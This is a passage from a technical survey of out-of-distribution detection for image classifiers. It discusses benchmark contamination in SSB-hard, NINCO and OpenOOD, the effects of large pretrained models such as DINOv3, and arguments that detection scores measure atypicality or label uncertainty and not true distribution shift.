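### SSB-hard, NINCO and ImageNet-OOD

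Splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes, as in open-set recognition, keeps the image style the same, so a detector has to rely on content, but a small dataset leaves few classes to test. The Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) of 2022 applied the idea to ImageNet. It takes its unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1k, and sorts them into easy and hard sets by their distance from the known classes in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree. The version of SSB-hard that Zhang and colleagues use has 49,000 images in 980 classes.

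The WordNet tree did not prevent overlap between known and unknown classes. SSB-hard treats "rainbow lorikeet" as unknown even though "lorikeet" is a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known objects in 41.6% of the images they sampled. A detector that agreed perfectly with their labels would have an AUROC of only about 79%. It would score the other 58.4% as more anomalous than every in-distribution image, but an image with a known object would score as more anomalous than a random in-distribution image only half the time.

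Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set requires checking the images by hand. They made NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image. They removed an image if an object from a known class was even partly visible, or if they could not tell whether one was. They read the class names strictly. They excluded Sumatran orangutans because one of the names of the known class is "orangutan", although its Latin name covers only the Bornean species. They kept northern elephant seals because the known class is sea lions, which does not include them.

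On NINCO, Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K had the lowest average miss rate, but its miss rate varied widely between classes. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, mostly as sea lions, and 91% of the cat-faced spiders. Many people would find those hard too, but the detector also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A model can distinguish at least the seals, since a similar transformer trained to classify the ImageNet-21K classes labeled 92% of them as fur seals.

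ImageNet-OOD is a larger collection checked by hand for the same purpose. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that it has 31,807 images in 637 classes and describes it as a test of semantic shift.

### Blank images and noise

Alongside NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues published 17 "unit tests", each with 400 artificial images that any good detector should flag. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Some tests consist of plain black, white or grey images, which a real system might receive when a camera breaks or something covers the lens.

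Many detectors that did well on natural photographs failed on simple synthetic images. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, trained only on ImageNet-1k, both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution. They also accepted every image in a test labelled "Rad", probably Rademacher noise, in which each value is randomly one of two extremes. The softmax score accepted none of these images but accepted 60.5% of those in another test.

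ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. A score based on the angle between an image's features and the class averages failed several tests on only seven. The 2021 research agenda had noted that detectors could not reliably flag random noise. Two years later, whether they could depended on the combination of score and network, and some of the most sophisticated scores did worst.

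### OpenOOD

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) made the first large shared comparison in *OpenOOD*, implementing 35 methods and nine benchmarks, four of them for OOD detection. They ran each method once. On ImageNet near-OOD, the nearest-neighbour method had the highest AUROC, at 80.8%, compared with 69.3% for the softmax score. They also concluded that training on extra outliers seemed unnecessary.

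Neither result held up in OpenOOD v1.5, the revision by Zhang and colleagues. Nearest neighbours scored 71.1% on ImageNet near-OOD and the softmax score reached 76.0%, again with a ResNet-50. The change of test sets probably explains much of the reversal. The first version's near-OOD group consisted of iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, the heavily contaminated Species, and ImageNet-O, which was selected to fool a ResNet-50. Version 1.5 replaced the group with SSB-hard and NINCO, and counted iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as far-OOD.

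Outlier exposure scored 76.4% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD in the first version of OpenOOD. Its outlier data was all of TinyImageNet, which includes some of the known classes, so the network was being trained to give low-confidence predictions on images it was supposed to recognize. With the overlap removed in v1.5, it scored 94.8%, the best result among the post-hoc and training methods on that test.

OpenOOD v1.5 covers nearly 40 methods and four standard benchmarks, whose ID sets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1k and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues trained the networks three times for each benchmark except ImageNet-1k. The table gives the AUROC in percent for the main post-hoc methods, with near-OOD before the slash and far-OOD after it.

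| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| ODIN | 82.87 / 87.96 | 80.27 / 91.71 | 74.75 / 89.47 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 / 92.20 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
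| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |

On ImageNet-1k, the best of the eight methods, ASH, improved on the 2016 softmax baseline by 10.5 points on far-OOD but only 2.2 points on near-OOD. Five of the other seven did worse than the baseline on near-OOD, as did all eight on ImageNet-200.

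Because the ImageNet test sets are sorted by difficulty, scores on the near-OOD sets are bound to be lower, but this doesn't explain why progress on them has been slower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD data. Contamination in SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets, may also contribute by limiting how much a good detector can improve its score there.

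No method was best on every benchmark. ASH led on ImageNet-1k but was the worst in the table on CIFAR-10, where it scored almost 13 points below the baseline on near-OOD. Nearest neighbours showed the reverse pattern. Methods that change how the classifier is trained did well on the CIFAR benchmarks but generally did not beat post-hoc methods on ImageNet. Results also depended on the network, with both ASH and ReAct doing much worse on transformers.

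Outlier exposure helped mainly when the training outliers resembled the test outliers. On CIFAR-100 it had the best near-OOD score, 88.3%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the similarity between its training outliers and TinyImageNet. On far-OOD it scored 81.4%, lower than several methods that used no training outliers.

The highest near-OOD score on ImageNet-1k came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method designed to help classifiers cope with altered images by blending each training image with distorted copies of itself. AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16%, and the softmax score's from 76.02% to 77.49%. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that varied training images make the network rely less on accidental patterns, which unfamiliar images may also contain.

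### Treating altered images as familiar

The standard benchmarks leave out known objects in unusual pictures, which deployed systems see constantly. Zhang and colleagues added such images in what they call full-spectrum detection. The OOD sets stay the same, but the ID set also includes covariate-shifted images from three sources: ImageNet-C, which has 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths; ImageNet-R, which has drawings and other changes of style; and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected sample of the same classes. A detector now loses points if it gives a blurred photo of a dog a higher OOD score than a photo of an unknown animal.

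Most methods lost more than ten points. On ImageNet-1k, the softmax score fell from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD. MOS, which groups the classes into broader categories during training, lost the least on near-OOD, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%. The best near-OOD result was 69.66%, from AugMix combined with SHE, which scores an image by comparing it with a stored template for each class.

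Zhang and colleagues also argue that rejecting the blurred dog wastes the classifier's ability to cope with blur. But that ability was limited in this test. The standard ResNet-50 correctly classified only 54.35% of the ordinary and altered images combined, compared with 76.18% of the ordinary images alone. Many of the alarms counted as false may therefore be for images that the classifier got wrong, and an operator might want those alarms. The test measures whether a detector can distinguish new content from new appearance, and on near-OOD data the detectors of 2023 could barely do so.

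### Near-OOD results in 2026

By 2026, near-OOD scores had risen considerably with newer networks. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on EVA02-L, a large pretrained network with 305 million parameters. The best AUROC was 96.7% on NINCO, 96.2% on ImageNet-OOD and 92.7% on SSB-hard. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from whichever detector did best on that dataset. EVA02-L had also been trained on labelled images from ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard's "unknown" classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues had looked for an unfair advantage from this kind of training on NINCO and found no substantial one.

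The SSB-hard figure is also odd because it is well above 79%, which is what a detector would get if it agreed with the human inspectors and scored images containing known objects like any other in-distribution images. Unless the sample of 400 images was very unrepresentative, EVA02-L's detector must be giving high OOD scores to many images that contain known objects. It may be right about the main subject and miss a known object in the background, but some of the high scores that improve its SSB-hard result are errors by the benchmark's own definition of OOD.

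Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a much harder test from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images and left 2,597 without a known class. Two annotators independently examined each of these with the help of a description by GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label and pictures from the most similar known classes. A third annotator joined them to discuss disagreements. They accepted an image as OOD only if they could name what it showed and no known object was visible.

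The resulting dataset, Fi-ImageNet-1k, has 655 images in 522 classes. One image shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Of the other candidates, 962 contained an object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes and 980 remained ambiguous. Even among the 474 images that the earlier project had explicitly placed outside those classes, the annotators confirmed only 43%.

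Every combination of eight trained classifiers and 21 detectors accepted most of these images. The lowest miss rate was 64.4%, from a version of relative Mahalanobis distance on DINOv3-7B (6.7 billion parameters). EVA02-L missed 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. Models that match images with text did better when given a generated list of names for look-alike classes, but the best still missed 51.2%. Although there are only 655 images, the sampling error is under two points, far too small to explain these differences.

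Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard partly because it consists of images that people mistakenly accepted as members of known classes when ImageNet was built. It therefore tests fine distinctions well, but results on it are a poor estimate of how often a detector would fail on ordinary unknown objects.

The images may also not be OOD in the statistical sense. They make up 1.3% of the validation set, and if the 1.28 million training images contain such mistakes at the same rate, about 17,000 of them show unknown things under known labels. A classifier trained on Denison barbs labelled "electric ray" may therefore treat another Denison barb as in-distribution.

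### Recognizing the dataset

Some detectors use example OOD images to fit their scores. Researchers usually test such a detector on other images from the same OOD dataset. This shows that it has not memorized individual images, but it may still have learned to recognize the dataset. For example, a detector fitted on plant photographs could learn to flag anything that resembles a plant, which would not help it detect OOD textures.

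Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much of the reported gain comes from this. They fitted each detector twice and tested both versions on the same images. In the usual procedure, they fitted the detector on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. In the stricter procedure, they fitted it on only the benchmark's other OOD datasets. They call the difference between the two AUROCs the inflation. They used 11 public networks for ImageNet and trained six kinds of network for CIFAR-100, with OOD sets largely the same as those in OpenOOD v1.5.

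For a reference that needs no OOD data, they devised a score called VarRatio:

S(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c d_c(x)

Here d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image's features, scaled to length one, to class c. An image counts as familiar if it is close to one class and its distances to the classes vary widely.

The next table compares VarRatio with a detector that fits a weighted sum of the network's features. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over networks.

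| Detector and test | ImageNet-1k | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, nothing fitted | 89.13 | 80.84 |
| Weighted features, same OOD dataset | 98.91 | 94.51 |
| Weighted features, new OOD dataset | 91.65 | 74.70 |

On ImageNet, the fitted detector appeared to beat VarRatio by 9.8 points, but it led by only 2.5 points on a new dataset. On CIFAR-100, it appeared to lead by 13.7 points but fell 6.1 points behind on new data.

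Ordinary overfitting, where a model with too many parameters memorizes its training examples, does not explain this. Lee and Kang fitted neural networks with 13 to about 540,000 parameters to the same 13 inputs. From the smallest network to the largest, the inflation grew by only 1.6 points, and the score on new datasets hardly changed.

Whether the detector could tell which known classes an image resembled mattered more. Lee and Kang gave one detector an image's distances to all the classes in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size. Sorting hides which distance belongs to which class. It reduced the inflation from 8.3 points to 3.1 on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100. The inflation was smaller with sorted distances on all 17 networks.

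They also derived a formula for detectors that use a weighted sum. Let Δ_t be the shift from the average ID image to the average image of OOD dataset t, in units that account for the spread of the data. A detector fitted on t points along Δ_t and benefits from its whole length. A detector fitted on the other datasets points along their average shift. If the angle between the two directions is θ_t, it benefits only from the part ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t, so the loss is

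‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

With 13 inputs that hide class identity, the average length was 1.61 and the average cosine was 0.891, which gives a predicted loss of about 0.18. The measured loss was 0.17. With 13 random combinations of features, which can reveal class identity, the length was 0.55 and the cosine was 0.403, which gives a predicted loss of about 0.33. The measured loss was 0.41. Across 274 combinations of inputs and networks, the predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.973. The formula assumes that ID and OOD data have the same spread, and Lee and Kang tested only two kinds of fitted detector on two benchmarks.

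These results do not invalidate the OpenOOD rankings, because Lee and Kang found practically no inflation when they tuned a single constant on OpenOOD's designated validation data, and many post-hoc methods have only one or two such settings. The results cast more doubt on older figures for methods that fitted several weights to each OOD dataset. The 2018 Mahalanobis paper fitted such weights to combine several layers, and reported a miss rate of 3.6% on house numbers. In OpenOOD v1.5, the combined version scored 60.4% on CIFAR-10 near-OOD and 73.9% on far-OOD, well below the plain Mahalanobis distance on both.

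VarRatio had an average near-OOD AUROC of 82.0% over the 11 ImageNet networks, compared with 77.2% for the softmax score. On CIFAR-100 near-OOD, VarRatio had 76.5% and the softmax score had 78.1%. None of the ten other detectors in the comparison beat the softmax score on this benchmark by more than a percentage point.

An operator who relied on the usual procedure would badly underestimate how many OOD inputs the detector misses. On ImageNet, the weighted sum of features missed 5.0% of OOD inputs when it had seen part of the OOD dataset, and 35.3% when the dataset was new. On CIFAR-100, the miss rate rose from 26.2% to 79.8%.

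## What large pretrained vision models changed

A classifier learns features that separate its own classes, and its training doesn't require it to learn others. A network trained on cats and dogs need not learn to detect wheels or wings, so it may give an aeroplane much the same features as a dog. If it does, no score computed from those features could distinguish the two.

In pretraining, a developer trains a network on a large and varied collection of images, either labelled with thousands of classes or unlabelled, before adapting it to a narrower task, such as telling cats from dogs. The network learns to separate wheels, wings, fur and much else that the final task doesn't require, and a detector can use whatever distinctions survive the adaptation. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, added that broad pretraining makes a network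 less prone to shortcuts, which are accidental cues that suffice for a narrow task.

### Fine-tuned transformers

Fort and colleagues used Vision Transformers (ViT) pretrained on ImageNet-21K. These networks cut an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights on CIFAR-100 without using any outliers, then computed the Mahalanobis distance on the network's features.

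The best network reached an AUROC of 96% with CIFAR-10 as the unknown data, compared with 85% for the best earlier method. The plain softmax score on the same network gave 92%, so most of the gain came from the network.

The researchers also tried the task by hand, picking out the CIFAR-10 images from a mixture, and scored about 96%. The comparison is loose because a person who only answers yes or no gets an AUROC equal to the average of their accuracies on the two datasets, while a detector's AUROC also reflects how well it ranks the doubtful cases. Some of the network's worst errors came from mislabeled images, such as a fox that CIFAR-10 labels as a cat. Others came from overlapping classes, since vans appear under "automobile" in CIFAR-10 and under "bus" in CIFAR-100.

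A second experiment used bacterial DNA. The classifier had to recognize ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 from 250-letter sequences, and the test outliers came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer by hiding 15% of the letters and training it to fill them in, then fine-tuned it on the ten classes. The AUROC rose from 66% to 77%, but the 66% came from a convolutional network without pretraining, so the gain combines the effects of pretraining and a new architecture. Detection was still poor, since catching 95% of the unknown bacteria would mean wrongly flagging 68% of the known ones, compared with 78% for the earlier network.

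### A few known outliers

Fort and colleagues then gave the detector a handful of examples of the unknown classes, which they called few-shot outlier exposure. They kept the pretrained network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its features, with one output for each of the K known classes and one for each of the O outlier classes. The familiarity score is the total probability of the known classes:

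p(in | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over the K known classes

When the method has one outlier image for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, it shows each image 500 times to match the 500 images in each known CIFAR-100 class. Without this repetition, the ten outliers would have little effect among the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images.

For a network already fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, one example per outlier class raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 to 98.7%, and ten raised it to 99.46%. Without fine-tuning, one example gave 88.7% and ten gave 95.7%. On the bacteria, 100 examples per outlier class raised the AUROC to 88%.

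The test outliers belonged to the same classes as the examples, so these scores may be inflated in the way Lee and Kang later measured. The method instead suits operators who have already found a new kind of outlier, a use Fort and colleagues also had in mind. A few examples may then be enough to catch more of the same kind.

### Architecture, training recipe and data

The 2021 results suggested that transformers were better at out-of-distribution detection than older networks, but the transformers had also been trained on far more data than a network trained on CIFAR-100 alone. Zhang and colleagues removed that advantage in OpenOOD v1.5 by comparing a ResNet-50 with two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-T, all trained only on ImageNet-1k. The transformers classified images more accurately (about 81% against 76%) but had no clear advantage in detection. The detection methods ASH and ReAct worked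 much worse on transformers than on ResNets, while the relative Mahalanobis distance worked better.

Architecture may still matter when pretraining is broad. In Fort and colleagues' experiments, a large ResNet pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached 90.1% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, while a ViT with about the same classification accuracy reached 95.5%. MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, reached 95.3%, so attention is probably not essential. A smaller pretrained ResNet reached 81.7%, below the earlier record, so pretraining on many classes does not guarantee a good detector.

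How a network is trained can affect OOD detection even when its architecture and data stay the same. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, against eight OOD datasets. The networks were all trained on ImageNet-1k alone and differed only in their training methods.

More accurate networks tended to be better at detection, up to the standard ResNet-50's accuracy of about 76%. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, which is too small to show much of a decline but means that accuracy was no longer a useful guide to detection. The most accurate network, trained with a recipe called TorchVision 2, classified 80.9% of images correctly but had an average detection AUROC of 74.3%, compared with 89.1% for the standard network.

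TorchVision 2 blends pairs of training images and pastes pieces of one image into another, among other techniques. According to the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, this cut the variance of the features to less than a quarter of its former value and pushed many more activations close to zero, which disrupted the pattern of spikes that ReAct depends on. On plant photographs from iNaturalist, ReAct's FPR@95 (with OOD inputs as positive) rose from 16.8% with the standard network to 88.6% with TorchVision 2. Scores based on distances between features degraded less.

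This helps explain why ReAct fails on transformers, since it can also fail on a ResNet if the training changes the activations. Transformers are usually trained with elaborate recipes of this sort, so the OpenOOD comparison may partly reflect the recipes rather than the architecture. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four transformers trained only on ImageNet-1k and found the same pattern of higher accuracy without better detection.

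In their breakdown of the variation in AUROC, the kind of OOD data accounted for 34%, the pairing of network with detector for 21%, the network alone for 10%, and the detector alone for only 7%. A detector's average rank on a leaderboard is therefore a weak reason to choose it for a particular network.

Broader data gave a clearer improvement. Zhang and colleagues compared three ViT-Base classifiers. The first was trained on ImageNet-1k labels. The second was DINOv2, pretrained without labels on a much larger collection, with a linear probe (a final layer trained on its frozen features). The third was CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions and used without any training on ImageNet. DINOv2 beat the first classifier on every detection test, including those with blurred and restyled images. CLIP was much better on far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. Zhang and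 colleagues thought it was too early to judge CLIP because most detectors did not work with it.

DINOv2 was trained on a larger set of images than the ordinary classifier, and without labels. Krumpl and colleagues' collection of models helps separate the effects of these two differences, because it includes ResNet-50s pretrained without labels on ImageNet-1k alone. The best of these reached an average AUROC of 88.0%, below that of the standard network. Learning without labels therefore does not seem to help by itself, and the larger training set is the more likely explanation for DINOv2's results. The evidence is indirect, since those ResNet-50s used older training methods and a different architecture from DINOv2.

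### Larger frozen models

Fine-tuning pulls the images of each known class together, which helps a detector, but it can also erase distinctions that the task does not need. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how good the original features were. Fort and colleagues did better with fine-tuning, as the few-shot results show. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that DINOv2 was a strong detector without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k worsened results on three of four OOD datasets.

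In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) left the networks frozen and gave the detectors no class labels. Their main vision experiments used three sizes of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, pretrained on about 1.7 billion images. They compared two very different detectors.

The first is MD₀, the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the known images. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts MD₀, but here it is used alone as the detector.

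The second, ReSCOPED, looks at the local shape of the distribution. It trains a small network to remove noise from feature vectors z, which yields an estimate s(z) of the direction and rate at which the log-density rises around z. The detector then computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / (−Tr ∇s(z))

and flags an image if its value of T is rare among the known images. For a standard bell curve in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and the denominator is d. T is then ‖z‖²/d, which is close to 1 for nearly all points drawn from that curve.

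The table gives the AUROC in percent for the single Gaussian.

| Known data against unknown data | DINOv3 small | DINOv3 base | DINOv3 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers (far) | 99.7 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (near) | 86.4 | 92.3 | 97.0 |
| ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard (near) | 71.4 | 79.5 | 86.5 |
| ImageNet-200 against NINCO (near) | 70.0 | 80.0 | 90.8 |

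As model size increased, near-OOD detection improved greatly, the far-OOD score fell slightly, and the choice of detector mattered less. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between the Gaussian and ReSCOPED detectors shrank from 9.3 points with the small model to 3.7 with the base model and 0.5 with the large one. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% with the frozen large model, close to the 96% that Fort and colleagues achieved using labels and fine-tuning.

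These results required a large model. In OpenOOD v1.5, the simple softmax score on a ResNet-18 trained for ImageNet-200 had an average AUROC of 83.3% on the same two near-OOD sets. The Gaussian detector averaged 70.7% on the small DINOv3 model and 79.7% on the base model. Only the large model beat the ResNet, with 88.7%. The comparison is a little unfair to DINOv3 because the ResNet was trained with class labels, but a developer who has labels and little computing power might do better with the ResNet.

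A newer model of the same size isn't always better either. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the Gaussian detector scored 95.2% with the base-sized DINOv2 and 92.3% with the base-sized DINOv3. Three sizes of one model family and two detectors are also a narrow basis for a general scaling law. Larger models may not fix a more basic problem if the scores measure the wrong thing, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues.

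### Is far-OOD detection solved?

False-alarm rates for far-OOD detection are less reassuring than the AUROCs of 98% or 99% on house numbers and textures, which make the problem look solved. These are Fort and colleagues' results for the Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned transformers, in percent, again with OOD inputs as positive.

| Known classes | Unknown images | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
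| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 99.97 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.58 | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 98.51 | 4.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 99.03 | 4.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 97.80 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes | 93.95 | 29.22 |

Distinguishing Textures images from CIFAR-10 can be called solved, or nearly so. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are hazardous. About one alarm in six would be real at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, one in 201 at 1.90% (the rate for house numbers), and about one in 3,000 at 29.22%.

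With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, photographs of scenes gave more false alarms (29.2%) than the near-OOD images from CIFAR-10 (18.7%). CIFAR-100 has classes such as forest, mountain and road, so scenes are not really far from it, although OpenOOD v1.5 labels them far-OOD. Whether a dataset counts as far-OOD depends on the dataset it is paired with, so the same label can be wrong for some pairs.

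How hard a test set is also depends on the network. With a frozen DINOv1, the first model in the DINO series, Barkley and colleagues measured an AUROC of 89.5% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but only 76.1% against house numbers, which were supposed to be easier to detect. In the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, results for handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and synthetic images often varied more between training recipes than the near-OOD results did. A developer who tests only on difficult images could therefore miss a failure on simple ones.

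Small changes near the top of the AUROC scale can also matter. Barkley and colleagues do not report FPR@95, but if the scores for known and unknown images followed bell curves of equal width, the fall in AUROC from 99.7% to 98.3% on house numbers would raise that false-alarm rate from about 1.3% to about 9%.

### Unknown to the task, familiar to the model

Fort and colleagues tested whether their transformer could detect CIFAR-10 images as unknown, but it had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has labelled classes for all ten CIFAR-10 categories, including aeroplanes, cats and horses. These categories were OOD only in the sense that they did not belong to CIFAR-100. The same must be true of many "unknown" classes in tests of DINOv3. Its 1.7 billion pretraining images very likely include doughnuts and fur seals, which are both unknown classes in NINCO.

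For many purposes this is harmless. If a system should only handle one factory's products, its operator wants it to reject a doughnut, and a model that has learned to recognize doughnuts well will probably do this better. But pretraining on such objects makes the benchmarks a weak test of how a detector would respond to something that did not exist, or that nobody had photographed, when the model was pretrained.

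The size of this advantage is uncertain. Fort and colleagues compared a transformer pretrained with labels to one pretrained without them, stopping the first early so that both had almost the same accuracy on CIFAR-100. The AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 93.1% with labels and 88.8% without. Named classes in the pretraining data may account for about four points, although labels could also help in other ways, and the network pretrained without labels may still have seen the same objects. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues found no substantial advantage. Krumpl and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only networks trained on ImageNet-1k, so their results don't measure the advantage.

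A clean experiment would pretrain the same network twice, once with the unknown classes and once without them, and compare the detectors, but none of these studies did that. The bacterial DNA test comes closest to testing new classes, because the pretraining data contained no sequences from the 60 test classes. Its AUROC was 77%, far below the figures for images. Short DNA sequences from related bacteria may be harder to tell apart than photographs, so novelty alone may not explain the gap.

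## Why atypical, uncertain and out-of-distribution are different things

Pretraining gives a detector better features, but the detector still computes the same kinds of score from them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), argues that these scores measure the wrong thing. A feature score measures how atypical the network's representation of an input is, and a logit score measures how uncertain the network is about which known label to assign. Neither is enough to determine whether the input came from a different distribution, which is what the operator wants to know.

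### Distinctions the classifier never learned

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network classified 95% of the test images correctly. Li and colleagues then tested it on images of dogs. Fur and ears are enough to tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck, so the training task didn't require the network to learn what separates cats from dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance.

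*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes a similar argument about training sets that contain only one kind of image. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help with the diagnosis, although it would help reject a holiday photograph. The paper proves that a network that keeps only the information its task requires will discard such domain features completely. Real networks compress less perfectly, so the loss is usually partial.

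Three classes are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also tested four networks trained on ImageNet-1k. For each network, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from the features of both ID and OOD images. No real detector has this advantage, yet the oracle still made errors on new images from the harder OOD sets. They call the shortfall in its AUROC irreducible, which is a little strong, because a more flexible classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot, and another network might have more useful features.

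Even when the features contain the distinction, a detector has to find it among hundreds of irrelevant directions. Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the best 32, 64, 128 or 256 principal components, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the components that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone, but they brought little or no improvement on the vision transformers.

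### Uncertainty about the label

An ordinary photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, which are all ImageNet classes, so the network may divide its probability among them. When Li and colleagues compared ImageNet images that had several correct labels with images from ImageNet-OOD, logit scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%.

A classifier can also be confident about inputs from outside its training distribution. A small network trained on cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet was as confident about striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, softmax-score thresholds that accepted 95% of the ID images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD images as ID.

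Li and colleagues found the same problem in a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A detector using logit scores accepted at least 95% of new sentence pairs based on image captions, which is no better than random guessing. But the task had not changed, so this was a covariate shift, and an operator might well want the model to accept those pairs.

Some researchers try to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. One way is to check whether several separately trained networks disagree. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as the in-distribution data grows, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. In their experiment with an approximate Bayesian classifier, more training data made detection worse. The objection is weaker for very flexible networks, which can agree on all the training data and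 still disagree elsewhere.

Label uncertainty is a more sensible measure if the operator mainly wants to know when the classifier is likely to be wrong.

### Adding outliers or scale

Training on example outliers can teach the network some of the missing distinctions. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outliers from 597 other classes, and detection improved on most test sets, but not on handwritten digits. Accuracy on altered or newly collected images of the known classes fell by more than 10%. An operator who wants the classifier to recognize a dog in a blurred photo would get better detection but lose a lot of accuracy on such images.

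In another experiment, the network had an explicit "anything else" class. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the training outliers were cups and skyscrapers. The network recognized bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The errors decreased only slowly as networks got larger. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks, the largest of which was a DINOv2 model. With that model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than five points below perfect, and the best practical score did worse than the oracle.

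Some apparent detection failures come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test whose "OOD" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper treats this as a separate problem from the one Li and colleagues describe. It also reports a gap between an oracle and detectors without OOD data.

### Modelling the data directly

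A generative model avoids the classifier's shortcuts by learning the distribution of the inputs themselves. It estimates p_in(x), the probability density of ordinary data at x, and the detector flags inputs with a low density. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that x is OOD also depend on the density of the OOD data:

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [π / (1 − π)] · p_out(x) / p_in(x)

Here π is the share of OOD inputs. Without some assumption about p_out, even a perfect estimate of p_in cannot give the odds.

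Li and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions of standard deviation 1, with ordinary data centred on 0 and OOD data on 2. The true density of the ordinary data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks them by how far right they lie and gets about 92%. It does better because the OOD data happen to lie mostly on the side it treats as less likely.

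The same thing can happen with real features. When Li and colleagues deliberately worsened the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance by moving its covariance towards the identity matrix, detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

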